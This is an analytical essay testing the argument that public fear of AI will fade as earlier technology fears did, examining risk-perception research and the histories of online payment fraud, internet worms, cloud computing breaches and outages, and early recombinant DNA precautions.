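# Normalization arguments in technology risk and when they were wrong

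## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

A normalization argument is the inference that a technology that alarms people today will prove acceptable, because earlier technologies that alarmed people did. People feared the internet when it was new, and later cloud computing (renting storage and processing power in distant data centres), but within some years they used both without worry. Such fears are much older than computers. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes Greek philosophers who feared what writing would do to society and eighteenth-century critics who warned of an addiction to novels. By 2016 technology executives were applying the inference to artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 several columnists did so within two days of each other.

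Part of the argument is plainly true, since many fears of new technology did fade and some of them look foolish now. But fear and risk can change independently, so a fear can fade without the risk shrinking. Fear is a state of mind, which surveys can measure, while risk depends on how likely some harm is and how bad it would be.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses a similar phrase, normalization of deviance, for the process by which people in an organization gradually come to accept departures from a standard because none has yet caused disaster. Unlike the normalization argument, which is a claim people make in public debate, this process happens among colleagues, who may never put it into words.

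### The premises

Writers seldom spell the argument out in full. Assembled from its usual pieces, it runs:

1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. Those fears faded as the technologies came into wide use.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. Therefore the fear of AI will fade too, and AI needs no special response.

The argument's premises are about how people felt about earlier technologies, not whether those technologies caused harm, while its conclusion is about what anyone should do about AI. That conclusion depends on a further premise, that the old fears faded because the technologies were safe or became safe without unusual effort. People who use the argument mostly leave this premise unstated, and it has to be checked against the history of each technology.

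The argument also depends heavily on the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a September 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, defends this premise. It traces AI back through cloud computing, the internet, personal computers and mainframes to the binary logic of the 1930s, and credits the recent leap to more data and cheaper processing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. It also concedes that if AI were a technology like none before, the good record of the past two centuries would be "much less reassuring". That is fair, but AI's descent from earlier technologies does not by itself show that it is about as dangerous as they were.

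### The argument in use

*Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) states the argument compactly. It appeared in *Fortune* in June 2016, a few months after Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Eric Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Sebastian Thrun had worked on its self-driving cars. They recalled that critics had accused the first Kodak camera of destroying art, and that people had once thought electricity too dangerous. They wrote that "those fears subsided" when millions of people had these technologies in their hands and developers worked on them openly.

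The complaint about the camera concerned art rather than safety, so it is not much like the fear of electricity, which could kill people and still can. People grew comfortable with electricity over the same decades in which engineers added fuses, insulation and wiring codes, but the article describes only the change in feeling. It still urges people "to get to work", and points to Google's research on keeping AI systems interruptible and protecting them from cyberattack.

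Ten years later, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might be gone within five years. Public attention to AI risk surged, and many people immediately responded with the same historical argument.

On 17 September, George Pitcher, an Anglican priest and former journalist, wrote in *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) that the history of technology "is littered with such apocalyptic warnings". His examples were the 1990s network-scanning program SATAN, the Millennium Bug and nuclear power. He wrote that people once imagined villains in white coats when they thought of nuclear power and now see a clean source of energy, and that "something similar will occur" with AI.

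The next day the Irish site TechCentral.ie ran a column by Marie Boran, *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026). Her examples include 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a monster, and the "bicycle face" that Victorians expected women cyclists to develop. She predicted that in 30 years someone will write a column about "the Great AI Panic of the 2020s". Boran acknowledged that the loudest alarms now come from the people who build AI, which she called "a genuinely new development worth watching".

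In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) went further back in history, listing failed forecasts of doom, most of them about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next one to wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared a nuclear world war unavoidable. Later alarms about Japan, China and terrorism also subsided, and Mueller wrote that "cosmic alarmists were left with AI".

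Mueller also complains that the current warnings are hard to prove wrong. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent the war, so events could prove him wrong. A forecaster who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can claim in 2036 to have been 90 percent right. The complaint is reasonable, but the arithmetic also counts against the normalization argument. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the ten-year risk is 10 percent and that it is zero. Humanity survives the decade with probability 0.9 if the risk is 10 percent and 1 if it is zero. After ten safe years, the chance that the warning was correct has dropped from 50 percent to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent. Ten uneventful years would calm people a great deal but would be very weak evidence that they had been safe.

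People can doubt that AI will cause extinction without making this argument. In his post *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Coxon's scenario but insists that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. He may be right about extinction even if every historical analogy fails.

### Two forms of the claim

Many statements of the argument conflate a weak claim, that people will get used to AI, with a strong one, that AI will prove safe. History supports the weak claim fairly well, and Boran's prediction is an example of it. Somebody could write her column in 2056 even if AI had done a great deal of damage by then, as long as readers had come to see the damage as part of ordinary life.

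Cars are ordinary in this sense. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked 75 Americans whether the risks of various technologies were acceptable and, if not, how much safer each would have to become. On average, people who had first thought about risks said motor vehicles would have to be nearly eight times safer, while people who had first thought about benefits said nearly five times. The fear of cars has faded more completely than most other fears, but these respondents still did not consider cars safe enough.

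Using the strong form also requires checking that the evidence addresses the fear in question. In *The death of humanity*, an October 2026 commentary in *Fortune*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer points out that cars, printing and electric light each created more jobs than they destroyed, and that American unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 percent through 2025 and most of 2026. This evidence is relevant to fears about jobs. Messer then treats the fear of extinction as another story from the same people, who he thinks gain importance by telling it. Even if he is right about their motives, a century of employment figures is not evidence about whether people can keep control of a very capable machine.

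### Four reasons a fear can fade

What separates the weak form from the strong one in any particular case is the reason why people stopped worrying. There are four main possibilities:

1. The danger was never real.
2. The danger was real, and work reduced it.
3. The harm came, and people tolerated it or it fell on others.
4. The harm has not arrived yet, or nobody can see it.

Only cases in which the danger was never real, or in which people's work reduced it, support the claim that a feared technology will prove safe. In the other cases, people stopped worrying while the danger remained.

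A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist, and bicycle face is a clear example. Millions of women rode bicycles, and the predicted effect, which would have been visible on their faces, did not appear. Identifying a false alarm this way requires both wide exposure and a harm that observers would have noticed. "Grey goo", another of Boran's examples, meets neither condition. Eric Drexler imagined in 1986 that self-replicating nanomachines might consume the biosphere, and by 2004 he wished he had never coined the term. According to Boran, the Royal Society judged the scenario too distant to concern regulators. Such machines may be impossible, but nobody built one, so we have no experience of living safely with them.

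An absorbed risk is a real danger that a society has reduced, insured or contained enough to live with. Most of Pitcher's examples are of this kind. He worked on the Millennium Bug in the British Cabinet Office, and writes of it, "None of that happened because we were on top of it". He says SATAN caused no chaos because it was "a controlled tool", and he trusts "regulated free markets" to handle AI, as with nuclear power stations. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". These are good reasons for optimism if the facts bear them out, but they are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that AI needs no special response, because in each case a response made the difference. ITIF is more consistent, since it accepts in its commentary that the risks are real and asks for ordinary "evolving rules, practices, and system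 refinements".

Absorbed risks are also easy to mistake for false alarms. When people prevent a disaster, the danger can look imaginary afterwards. Because of this tendency, known as the preparedness paradox, a list of "panics that came to nothing" will usually include some real dangers that people dealt with.

Tolerated harm is harder to notice, partly because the people whose comfort counts in public debate may not be the people harmed. Risk perception researchers used to remind respondents that electricity endangers coal miners as well as anyone who touches a live wire. People can stop fearing the electricity in their homes while mining remains as dangerous as before.

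The remaining case is harm that is still to come or that nobody has measured. Alan Turing said in radio talks that people should expect thinking machines to take control, and Boran answers that "we're still here". But for decades after Turing spoke, no machine came near the abilities he had in mind, so people's survival during that time is not evidence about what such machines would do. Slow harms create the same false comfort. If an illness takes twenty years to develop, the technology that causes it will look safe for its first twenty years of use.

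Historians can often tell these possibilities apart by comparing public worry with injuries, deaths or losses over time. If harm fell before worry did, or along with it, and someone can name the work that lowered it, the risk was absorbed. If worry fell while harm stayed level or rose, people had learned to tolerate the harm. Where nobody has tracked harm, the case supports neither side until someone does. A technology can also change category over time, so the date when an observer declares the fear unfounded matters a good deal.

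### Why feelings are a poor gauge of danger

Research since the 1970s gives little support to the idea that public worry closely follows danger, so fading fear is weak evidence that a risk is shrinking. In technical work, risk is usually defined as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences (Kasperson et al., 1988). By this definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths equals the certainty of one death, but most people do not treat the two as equal. They also weigh whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

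In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues measured these judgments by asking members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants judged either the risk or the benefit of each item, said whether its present risk was acceptable, and rated it on nine scales, such as new or old, voluntary or involuntary, and controllable or uncontrollable. The ratings fell along two dimensions. "Dread risk" covers dangers that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. "Unknown risk" covers dangers that are new, involuntary, delayed or poorly understood. A technology can move down the unknown dimension just by getting older, so an old technology may frighten people less than a new one that is no more dangerous.

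Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated this study online in 2013. The 30 risks were ranked in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier (the rank correlation was 0.83), but attitudes to them had changed. The share of judgments that an item should be safer fell from half in 1978 to 26 percent in 2013, while the share that found the present risk acceptable rose from 40 to 66 percent. This is about as direct a measurement of fading concern as anyone has made, but the cause is uncertain. The original participants came from a liberal, environmentally minded group that may have had stricter standards. Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that many of the risks had declined. They cite smoking rates in the United States, which fell from 34 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 2011, and firearm deaths, which fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The support for their view comes from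 these figures and not from the survey answers, which would look the same under either explanation.

Two further results weaken the inference from acceptance to safety. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they saw as larger. By 2013 that relation had almost disappeared, so acceptance no longer indicated even that people believed something was safe. Participants in 2013 gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average they wanted little or no reduction in that risk. The second result concerns familiarity. Ratings of the 30 items moved almost a full point towards "old" on the seven-point scale of newness, but the average dread rating changed by no more than a hundredth of a point. Nuclear power still had the highest dread score, although cars kill far more people. The samples were small and different in kind, so these comparisons are rough, but they count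 against any simple rule that people stop fearing what they have lived with for long enough.

Defenders of the normalization argument are right that public fear and public calm are both unreliable guides to risk. Boran cites work by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear better than the underlying risk did. Fear is therefore weak evidence of danger, as is calm of safety when people have calmed down because newspapers dropped the subject.

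The psychologist Orben describes a four-step cycle in which newspapers, politicians and scientists move from one technology panic to the next. A technology panic is a period when the general population worries intensely about a particular technology. First, a technology spreads quickly and people connect it with a problem they already worry about, such as juvenile crime. Politicians then take up the cause, which is easy and wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory from earlier technologies, so they start again with the broadest question (does radio make children anxious?) and only slowly work towards better ones about particular children and programmes. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and concern moves to it.

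Radio went through the whole cycle of adoption, alarm and acceptance. Americans owned 17 million sets in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Today many parents would be delighted if their children listened to a radio play. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency and helped bring about restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression persisted, and critics later blamed it on video games and song lyrics. Research published in 1961 found that television did not make children more aggressive, but the campaign against television continued for decades. Orben writes that "society simply moves on" from such concerns, and that evidence did not relieve them in any of her cases.

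If that is right, the date at which a fear fades depends heavily on when the next technology appears, and a harmful technology could pass through the same four steps as a harmless one. Orben's cases all concern media and young people, where harm is diffuse and hard to measure, and her account may fit a reactor or a chemical plant much less well. She thinks the invention of a seriously harmful technology is "just a matter of time" and wants research that could identify it early, so she does not treat the cycle as a reason to relax. Drawing on the technology theorist David Collingridge, she worries that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

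## The internet and cloud computing

The internet and cloud computing, the two examples people cite most often against fears of AI, are better tests of the normalization argument than radio and comic books, for which researchers could not agree on what harm to count. Victims report thefts, outages last a known number of hours, and insurers publish estimates of what they expect to pay, so researchers can check what happened to the danger behind a particular early fear.

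People had many worries about the internet, from pornography to teenage loneliness. Two were specific enough to check: that paying by card online was unsafe, and that a single program could disable large numbers of machines at once.

The best-known piece of early pessimism about the internet, a February 1995 *Newsweek* article by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, predicted that the internet would disappoint, not that it would hurt anyone. Stoll doubted that anyone would buy books or airline tickets online, and he insisted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He was wrong about most of this, and people still share the article as a joke, but it is a failed business forecast rather than an example of a fear that faded. He mentioned only in passing that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the network, which was a fair remark in early 1995. Stoll also knew more than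 most people about the real dangers. In 1986 he had investigated a 75-cent error in the computer accounts of a Californian laboratory and traced it to a hacker in West Germany who was selling what he found to the KGB.

### Paying by card

The early internet carried most messages in readable form through computers that belonged to strangers. Anyone who controlled one of them could in principle copy a card number sent to a shop, and shoppers had no good way to tell a real shop's site from an imitation. Encryption largely solved the first problem and partly solved the second. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, released Secure Sockets Layer in 1995. The browser first obtains a certificate, in which a company trusted by the browser's makers vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. The browser and the site use that key to agree on a temporary secret key, then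 encrypt everything they send afterwards with it, so that anyone who copies the traffic can't read it. A successor protects nearly all web traffic today.

Encryption protects a card number only while it is being sent. Thieves could still steal the number from the shop that received it, and physical shops were vulnerable too. In 2013 thieves took some 40 million card numbers from the tills of the American chain Target. The law was shoppers' main protection against this kind of theft. Since 1970 US federal law has limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and around 2000 the card companies began to waive even that. The bank refunds the customer and can often recover the money from the shop if the card was not physically present. Banks and online shops therefore paid for the fraud, which gave them good reason to reduce it. They asked for the security code on the back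 of the card, checked billing addresses and wrote software to flag odd purchases.

These measures worked. The payments company CyberSource, which surveyed North American online merchants every year, estimated that they lost 3.6 percent of online revenue to fraud in 2000 and 0.9 percent in 2010. Sales grew so quickly that total losses still rose, from an estimated $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion. Online card fraud is nonetheless an absorbed risk, because the rate of loss fell by about three quarters and shoppers rarely paid for the fraud that remained.

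Theft over the internet did not decline along with it, because criminals found they could persuade people to send them money. Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and fraud accounted for 85 percent of that. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. In 2015 it had received only 288,000, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Reported losses were about $1.1 billion in 2015, so they grew nearly twentyfold in a decade, while American online retail sales grew less than fourfold. Some of the growth may come from more victims filing complaints, but that is unlikely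 to explain most of it.

The protections that made cards safe do little against this kind of fraud. More than half of the 2025 losses came from complaints involving cryptocurrency, and investment fraud was the costliest category. Someone who sends savings to a fake investment scheme has authorized the payment, so the $50 cap does not apply, and if the payment was in cryptocurrency, no card issuer can reverse it. Shoppers in 1995 worried that someone would steal their card numbers in transit, and engineers largely prevented that. Anyone who concluded from the engineers' success that money was safe online would have been wrong, because losses grew through other kinds of fraud.

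### One program, many machines

The fear that one program could disable many machines came true before most people had heard of the internet. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It entered machines through two flaws in widely used software and by guessing weak passwords, then searched for other machines to infect. Morris had written it to check whether a copy was already running, but one time in seven it stayed even if it found one, so copies piled up until the computers slowed to a halt. That night a student at Berkeley wrote in an email, "We are currently under attack," according to the FBI's retrospective *The Morris Worm*.

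GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Morris worm had infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days, and it apparently did no permanent damage. GAO estimated the loss at $100,000 to $10 million, a range repeated in That's Nonsense's *The day cyber security turned serious. The Morris Worm*. GAO still warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage and exposed sensitive information. The damage was limited because of how Morris had written the program, not because anyone had a defence ready.

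GAO also listed weaknesses that would matter for decades. No one was in charge of security across the internet, since each site looked after its own machines. Software makers were often slow to fix flaws, and many sites failed to install the fixes once they were available. In one later break-in, intruders used a flaw that the site already had the fix for.

In response to the worm, the Defense Department's research agency within days set up a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to warn sites about attacks and coordinate repairs. Other countries later founded similar teams. After a run of worms in 2003, Microsoft began to ship Windows with its firewall switched on and pushed users to accept automatic updates.

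In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The US National Security Agency had written a tool to exploit the flaw, and a group of hackers had obtained and published it. WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. As in 1988, a quirk in the program limited the damage. WannaCry checked a web address before it ran, and Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, halted the worm the day it began spreading by registering that address. The login-security company HYPR puts the cost at $4 billion to $8 billion, though the origin of that estimate is unclear.

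NotPetya followed six weeks later, hidden by its makers in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It used the same leaked tool, but it also stole passwords from each machine it entered, so one unpatched computer could be enough to bring down a company even if all its other machines were patched. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. The drugmaker Merck lost $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of its user directory in Ghana, which survived only because a power cut had taken that office offline.

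The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. It blamed the Russian military for what it called "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", The Washington Times (2018) reported. It had already blamed North Korea for WannaCry, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Large failures can also happen without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update to its own protective software.

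How well the world has absorbed this risk depends on whether one measures the share of computers infected or the damage done. The Morris worm reached about a tenth of all connected computers in 1988, while WannaCry reached far less than one percent in 2017, which suggests that automatic updates, firewalls and emergency teams do a lot of good. But over the same period, damage from the worst attack rose from at most $10 million to about $10 billion, at least a five-hundredfold increase after inflation. People had connected hospitals, ports and factories to the network over those years, and they continued to do so after 2017. Insurers have been more cautious. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

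Engineers made any given machine much less likely to be infected by a worm, while companies and governments tolerated a large increase in the damage a worm can do. Some of this is absorbed risk. On balance, the case belongs with the harms that occurred and that people learned to tolerate. Anyone who said in 1988 that a program like the Morris worm could one day do far more damage was right.

### What companies feared about the cloud

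Fear of cloud computing is better documented, because researchers surveyed potential customers while the technology was new. Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* describes a 2009 survey of more than 2,200 technology executives and decision-makers in five countries. Forty-nine percent of respondents at large companies and 51 percent at small and medium-sized ones gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using the cloud.

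The IT company Unisys got a similar figure from an online poll the same year. When asked "What do you see as your greatest barrier to moving to cloud?", 51 percent of 312 respondents named security and data privacy, according to Security Magazine's *Poll Shows Security Concerns as Cause of User Hesitancy* (2009). The question presupposed a barrier. *Security Key Concern in Cloud Computing, Unisys Survey Finds* (Burt, 2009) mentions that Unisys had also just announced a cloud strategy built around its own security product. The poll therefore deserves less weight than Forrester's survey. Burt also cited a survey by the consultancy Avanade, in which 500 IT professionals trusted in-house systems over the cloud by five to one.

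In 2010 ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and managers, surveyed 1,809 of its US members. Nearly half thought the risks of the cloud outweighed the benefits, according to Security Today's *Survey: Almost Half Of IT Professionals Say Cloud Computing Risks Outweigh Benefits*. Only 10 percent said their organizations planned to use the cloud for essential services.

Few of these people can have been speaking from experience, since only 3 percent of large companies and 4 percent of smaller ones in Forrester's survey rented virtual servers. In 2009 the research firm IDC asked 263 executives and their colleagues about the challenges of the cloud, and they ranked security, availability and performance as the top three, the same three as the year before. CRN's *IDC: Challenges Still Loom Over Cloud Services* reports that customers also feared being unable to leave a provider.

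Companies moved to the cloud anyway, but they may not have stopped worrying first. Poremba (2017), in *After 10 Years of Writing About Cloud Security, Concerns Haven't Changed Much*, described the cloud as ubiquitous in business. Yet in an online survey of more than 1,900 security professionals that year, 57 percent were still worried about data loss and 49 percent about privacy. The questions differ from those of 2009, so the percentages cannot show a trend. They still count somewhat against the premise that fears fade as a technology comes into wide use, because cloud use spread among people who went on worrying.

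### Ten quiet years and what followed

The journalist Mike Vizard discussed the same 2017 survey in *Coming to Terms with Fear and Loathing of Cloud Security*, a post on the blog of Barracuda, a company that sells security products. He wrote, "After 10 years of cloud computing, there have been no major breaches", referring to platforms that included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. He thought many of the concerns remained theoretical until somebody produced evidence to the contrary.

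Vizard acknowledged that a major breach might come one day, and his claim was defensible as a statement about the platforms themselves. But the ten years were less of a track record than they seem. If only 3 or 4 percent of companies were renting servers in 2009, the early years of that decade gave little evidence of what would happen once banks and foreign ministries were renting them too.

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the personal data of about 106 million people who had applied for Capital One credit cards. The bank kept the data on AWS and had misconfigured a firewall. Thompson sent the firewall a request that made it fetch temporary credentials from an internal AWS service and return them to her, which gave her access to the bank's storage. Capital One learned of the theft four months later from a stranger's email. It paid an $80 million fine to a bank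 regulator and $190 million to settle with customers.

The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft was more serious in kind, because the provider itself had failed. A group that investigators link to the Chinese state read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents. According to the Board, when a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital token signed with a secret key, and the mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. The intruders had obtained a signing key from 2016 and could issue their own tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but had put it off. The key should have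 worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. This gave the intruders access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department's staff had written an alert that monitored a log of who opened which mailbox, which they could see only because the department paid for a premium licence. By then the intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked. When the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had got the key.

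In 2024, thieves stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data in the cloud. They logged in with passwords that malware had collected from infected computers, in some cases years earlier, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity. The security firm Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organizations that might be affected. The thieves took AT&T's records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. Mandiant found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself.

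Breaches have continued. In November 2026, hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. International Business Times' *Hackers Breach US Air Force Flagship Cloud One Platform* (2026) describes disrupted software updates while Cyber Command tried to determine what data the hackers could have reached.

### How the risk came down

None of this drove customers away, partly because providers and customers had worked out ways to handle the danger. The basic one is a division of labour that the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer decides who may log in and which data to expose. The exact division depends on the service. A company that rents a bare server has to patch the operating system itself, while one that rents an email service leaves that to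 the provider. Under this scheme, customers were mainly responsible for preventing the Capital One and Snowflake thefts, and the provider for preventing the Microsoft intrusion.

Customers kept making the same mistakes even when it was clear who was responsible, so providers gradually changed their default settings. Eight months after the Capital One theft, AWS offered a version of its internal credential service that is much harder to trick the way Thompson did. Since 2023 it has blocked public access to new storage areas by default. Snowflake made a second proof of identity the default for people logging in to new accounts. Microsoft gave more customers free access to the kind of log that had exposed the 2023 intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all providers do the same.

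Outside auditors check many of these arrangements. Since 2011 a US federal programme, FedRAMP, has reviewed the security of cloud services before agencies use them, and private auditors do similar work for companies. Audits have limits. Microsoft's services had passed such reviews before 2023, and the Board asked the government to update FedRAMP and add special reviews after serious incidents. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

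The largest gain probably comes from specialist staff. A dental practice or a small manufacturer cannot employ people to watch for intruders all night, but a provider can spread the cost of such a team over millions of customers. After the Board's criticism, Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on security, which is more people than most of its customers employ in total.

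### Dependence on a few providers

All this made individual customers safer from theft, but more and more of them came to rely on the same few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market and account for 63 percent of world investment in cloud infrastructure, according to the consultancy Synergy, cited in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*Technical Outages Reveal the Fragility of the World's Dependence on Cloud Companies*, 2026).

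On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at AWS interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Other AWS services depended on it, and many companies depended on those services. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Amazon's doorbells and several British banks had outages for some or all of the day. AWS took about 15 hours to recover fully.

The outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 was larger. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their mail. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, engineers had shifted traffic from the Teams chat service to those gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. The servers would otherwise have coped with these three routine conditions together, but the defect made them stop responding. According to *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala,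 2026), Microsoft had introduced the defect in July, and the failure spread worldwide because safeguards meant to contain regional problems did not work.

Users in 74 countries and territories reported trouble within an hour, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). A judge in Manchester sent a jury home, British police asked people to phone because online crime reports were not arriving, and pharmacists warned of prescription delays.

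The insured cost was modest. In *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, Howard (2026) collected forecasts from several firms. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, expected insurers to pay less than $100 million, while the broker Acrisure expected $700 million. Even the highest forecast is a small fraction of the damage from NotPetya. However, these figures leave out most of what customers lost, since many policies do not cover a supplier's technical failure and others start to pay only after 8 to 12 hours. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re expected little effect on insurers, but warned about the risk of so many policyholders relying on one dominant provider.

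Cloud computing is also physically concentrated. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that drone strikes in March knocked out AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and that a faulty underground cable in October cut power to a Google site in London, disrupting banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours.

Respondents to IDC's 2009 survey listed availability alongside security as a concern and worried about being locked in to a provider. Their concerns about availability and lock-in have held up well. Lock-in is an example of the costly late change that worried Collingridge.

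### Whether the cloud is safer than what it replaced

Servers that companies run themselves have also been breached, so these incidents do not show that companies should have kept their own. In early 2021 attackers broke into tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in the version of Microsoft's Exchange mail software that customers run themselves. The cloud version did not have these flaws. In July 2025 attackers broke into the self-run servers of more than 400 organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, but the cloud service was not affected. Both attacks had far more victims than the 2023 cloud intrusion.

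Private systems also fail without being attacked. The six outages Kerravala cites all happened in the week of the Microsoft failure, and several did not involve the public cloud. A bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware systems locked customers out of their accounts for much of a day. Overloaded routers in the US air traffic control network led airlines to cancel 12,462 flights.

The comparison changes when many customers lose service at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own mail servers, and each server is down for ten days a year, at random. Together they lose 10,000 company-days of email a year, and on a typical day about 27 of them have no email. If they all move to one provider that fails for a single day a year, the loss drops to 1,000 company-days, but all 1,000 companies lose email on the same day. If risk is probability multiplied by consequences, the shared service is ten times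 safer. However, a pharmacy whose email is out can usually ask a nearby surgery or another branch for help, and this stops working when theirs is out too. The damage then grows faster than the number of customers affected, so the simple average understates the risk of the shared service. Nobody can say by how much until a large provider has been down for a week.

For an ordinary company worried about theft, the cloud is very likely the safer choice. The risks feared in the 2009 surveys were mainly absorbed by the work of providers, auditors and security staff, who have to keep at it, particularly as attackers have begun to use AI. But in 2017 that work did not yet explain all of the calm. Vizard could point to ten years without a major breach of a big platform, but for the provider's own keys and identity systems, this meant only that the harm had not happened yet.

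Experience has been less reassuring about unavailability and lock-in. When outages lasted hours, customers complained but tolerated the harm and stayed with their providers. None of the three largest providers has had a failure that lasted weeks, or an intruder who used a stolen master key to destroy data rather than read it, so companies have grown used to the cloud without experiencing either.

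## Recombinant DNA after the 1975 Asilomar conference

Unlike companies that moved to the cloud before learning how it could fail, biologists took precautions with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species, before anyone had come to harm. In 1974 they stopped some of their own experiments. They then agreed on strict rules, which they relaxed over several years as evidence suggested the danger was smaller than they had feared. This is probably the clearest case of people losing a fear because they had learned more about the danger.

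*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains the technique. Bacteria often carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A biologist extracts some plasmids and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, then cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog, in the same way. When the biologist mixes the two, some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist puts these plasmids back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy of the frog DNA. A bacterium has thousands of genes of its own and usually gains one gene or less, but a single gene could matter a great deal if, for example, it made a toxin.

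### What biologists feared

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, his student Janet Mertz had begun work in December 1970 on a plasmid that would carry SV40 DNA into bacteria. The plan was to use *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. When Mertz described it at a summer course, one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Time's *Doomsday* describes the worry as "a slow-ticking cancer time bomb in the human gut". Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

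Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. Several million people had received early polio vaccines that were grown in monkey kidney cells and contaminated with the virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that specialists who met in January 1973 knew of no change in cancer rates or types among these people, though a fuller study was still needed. But this evidence was about the virus alone, and nobody had experience of a gut bacterium that kept copying the virus's DNA.

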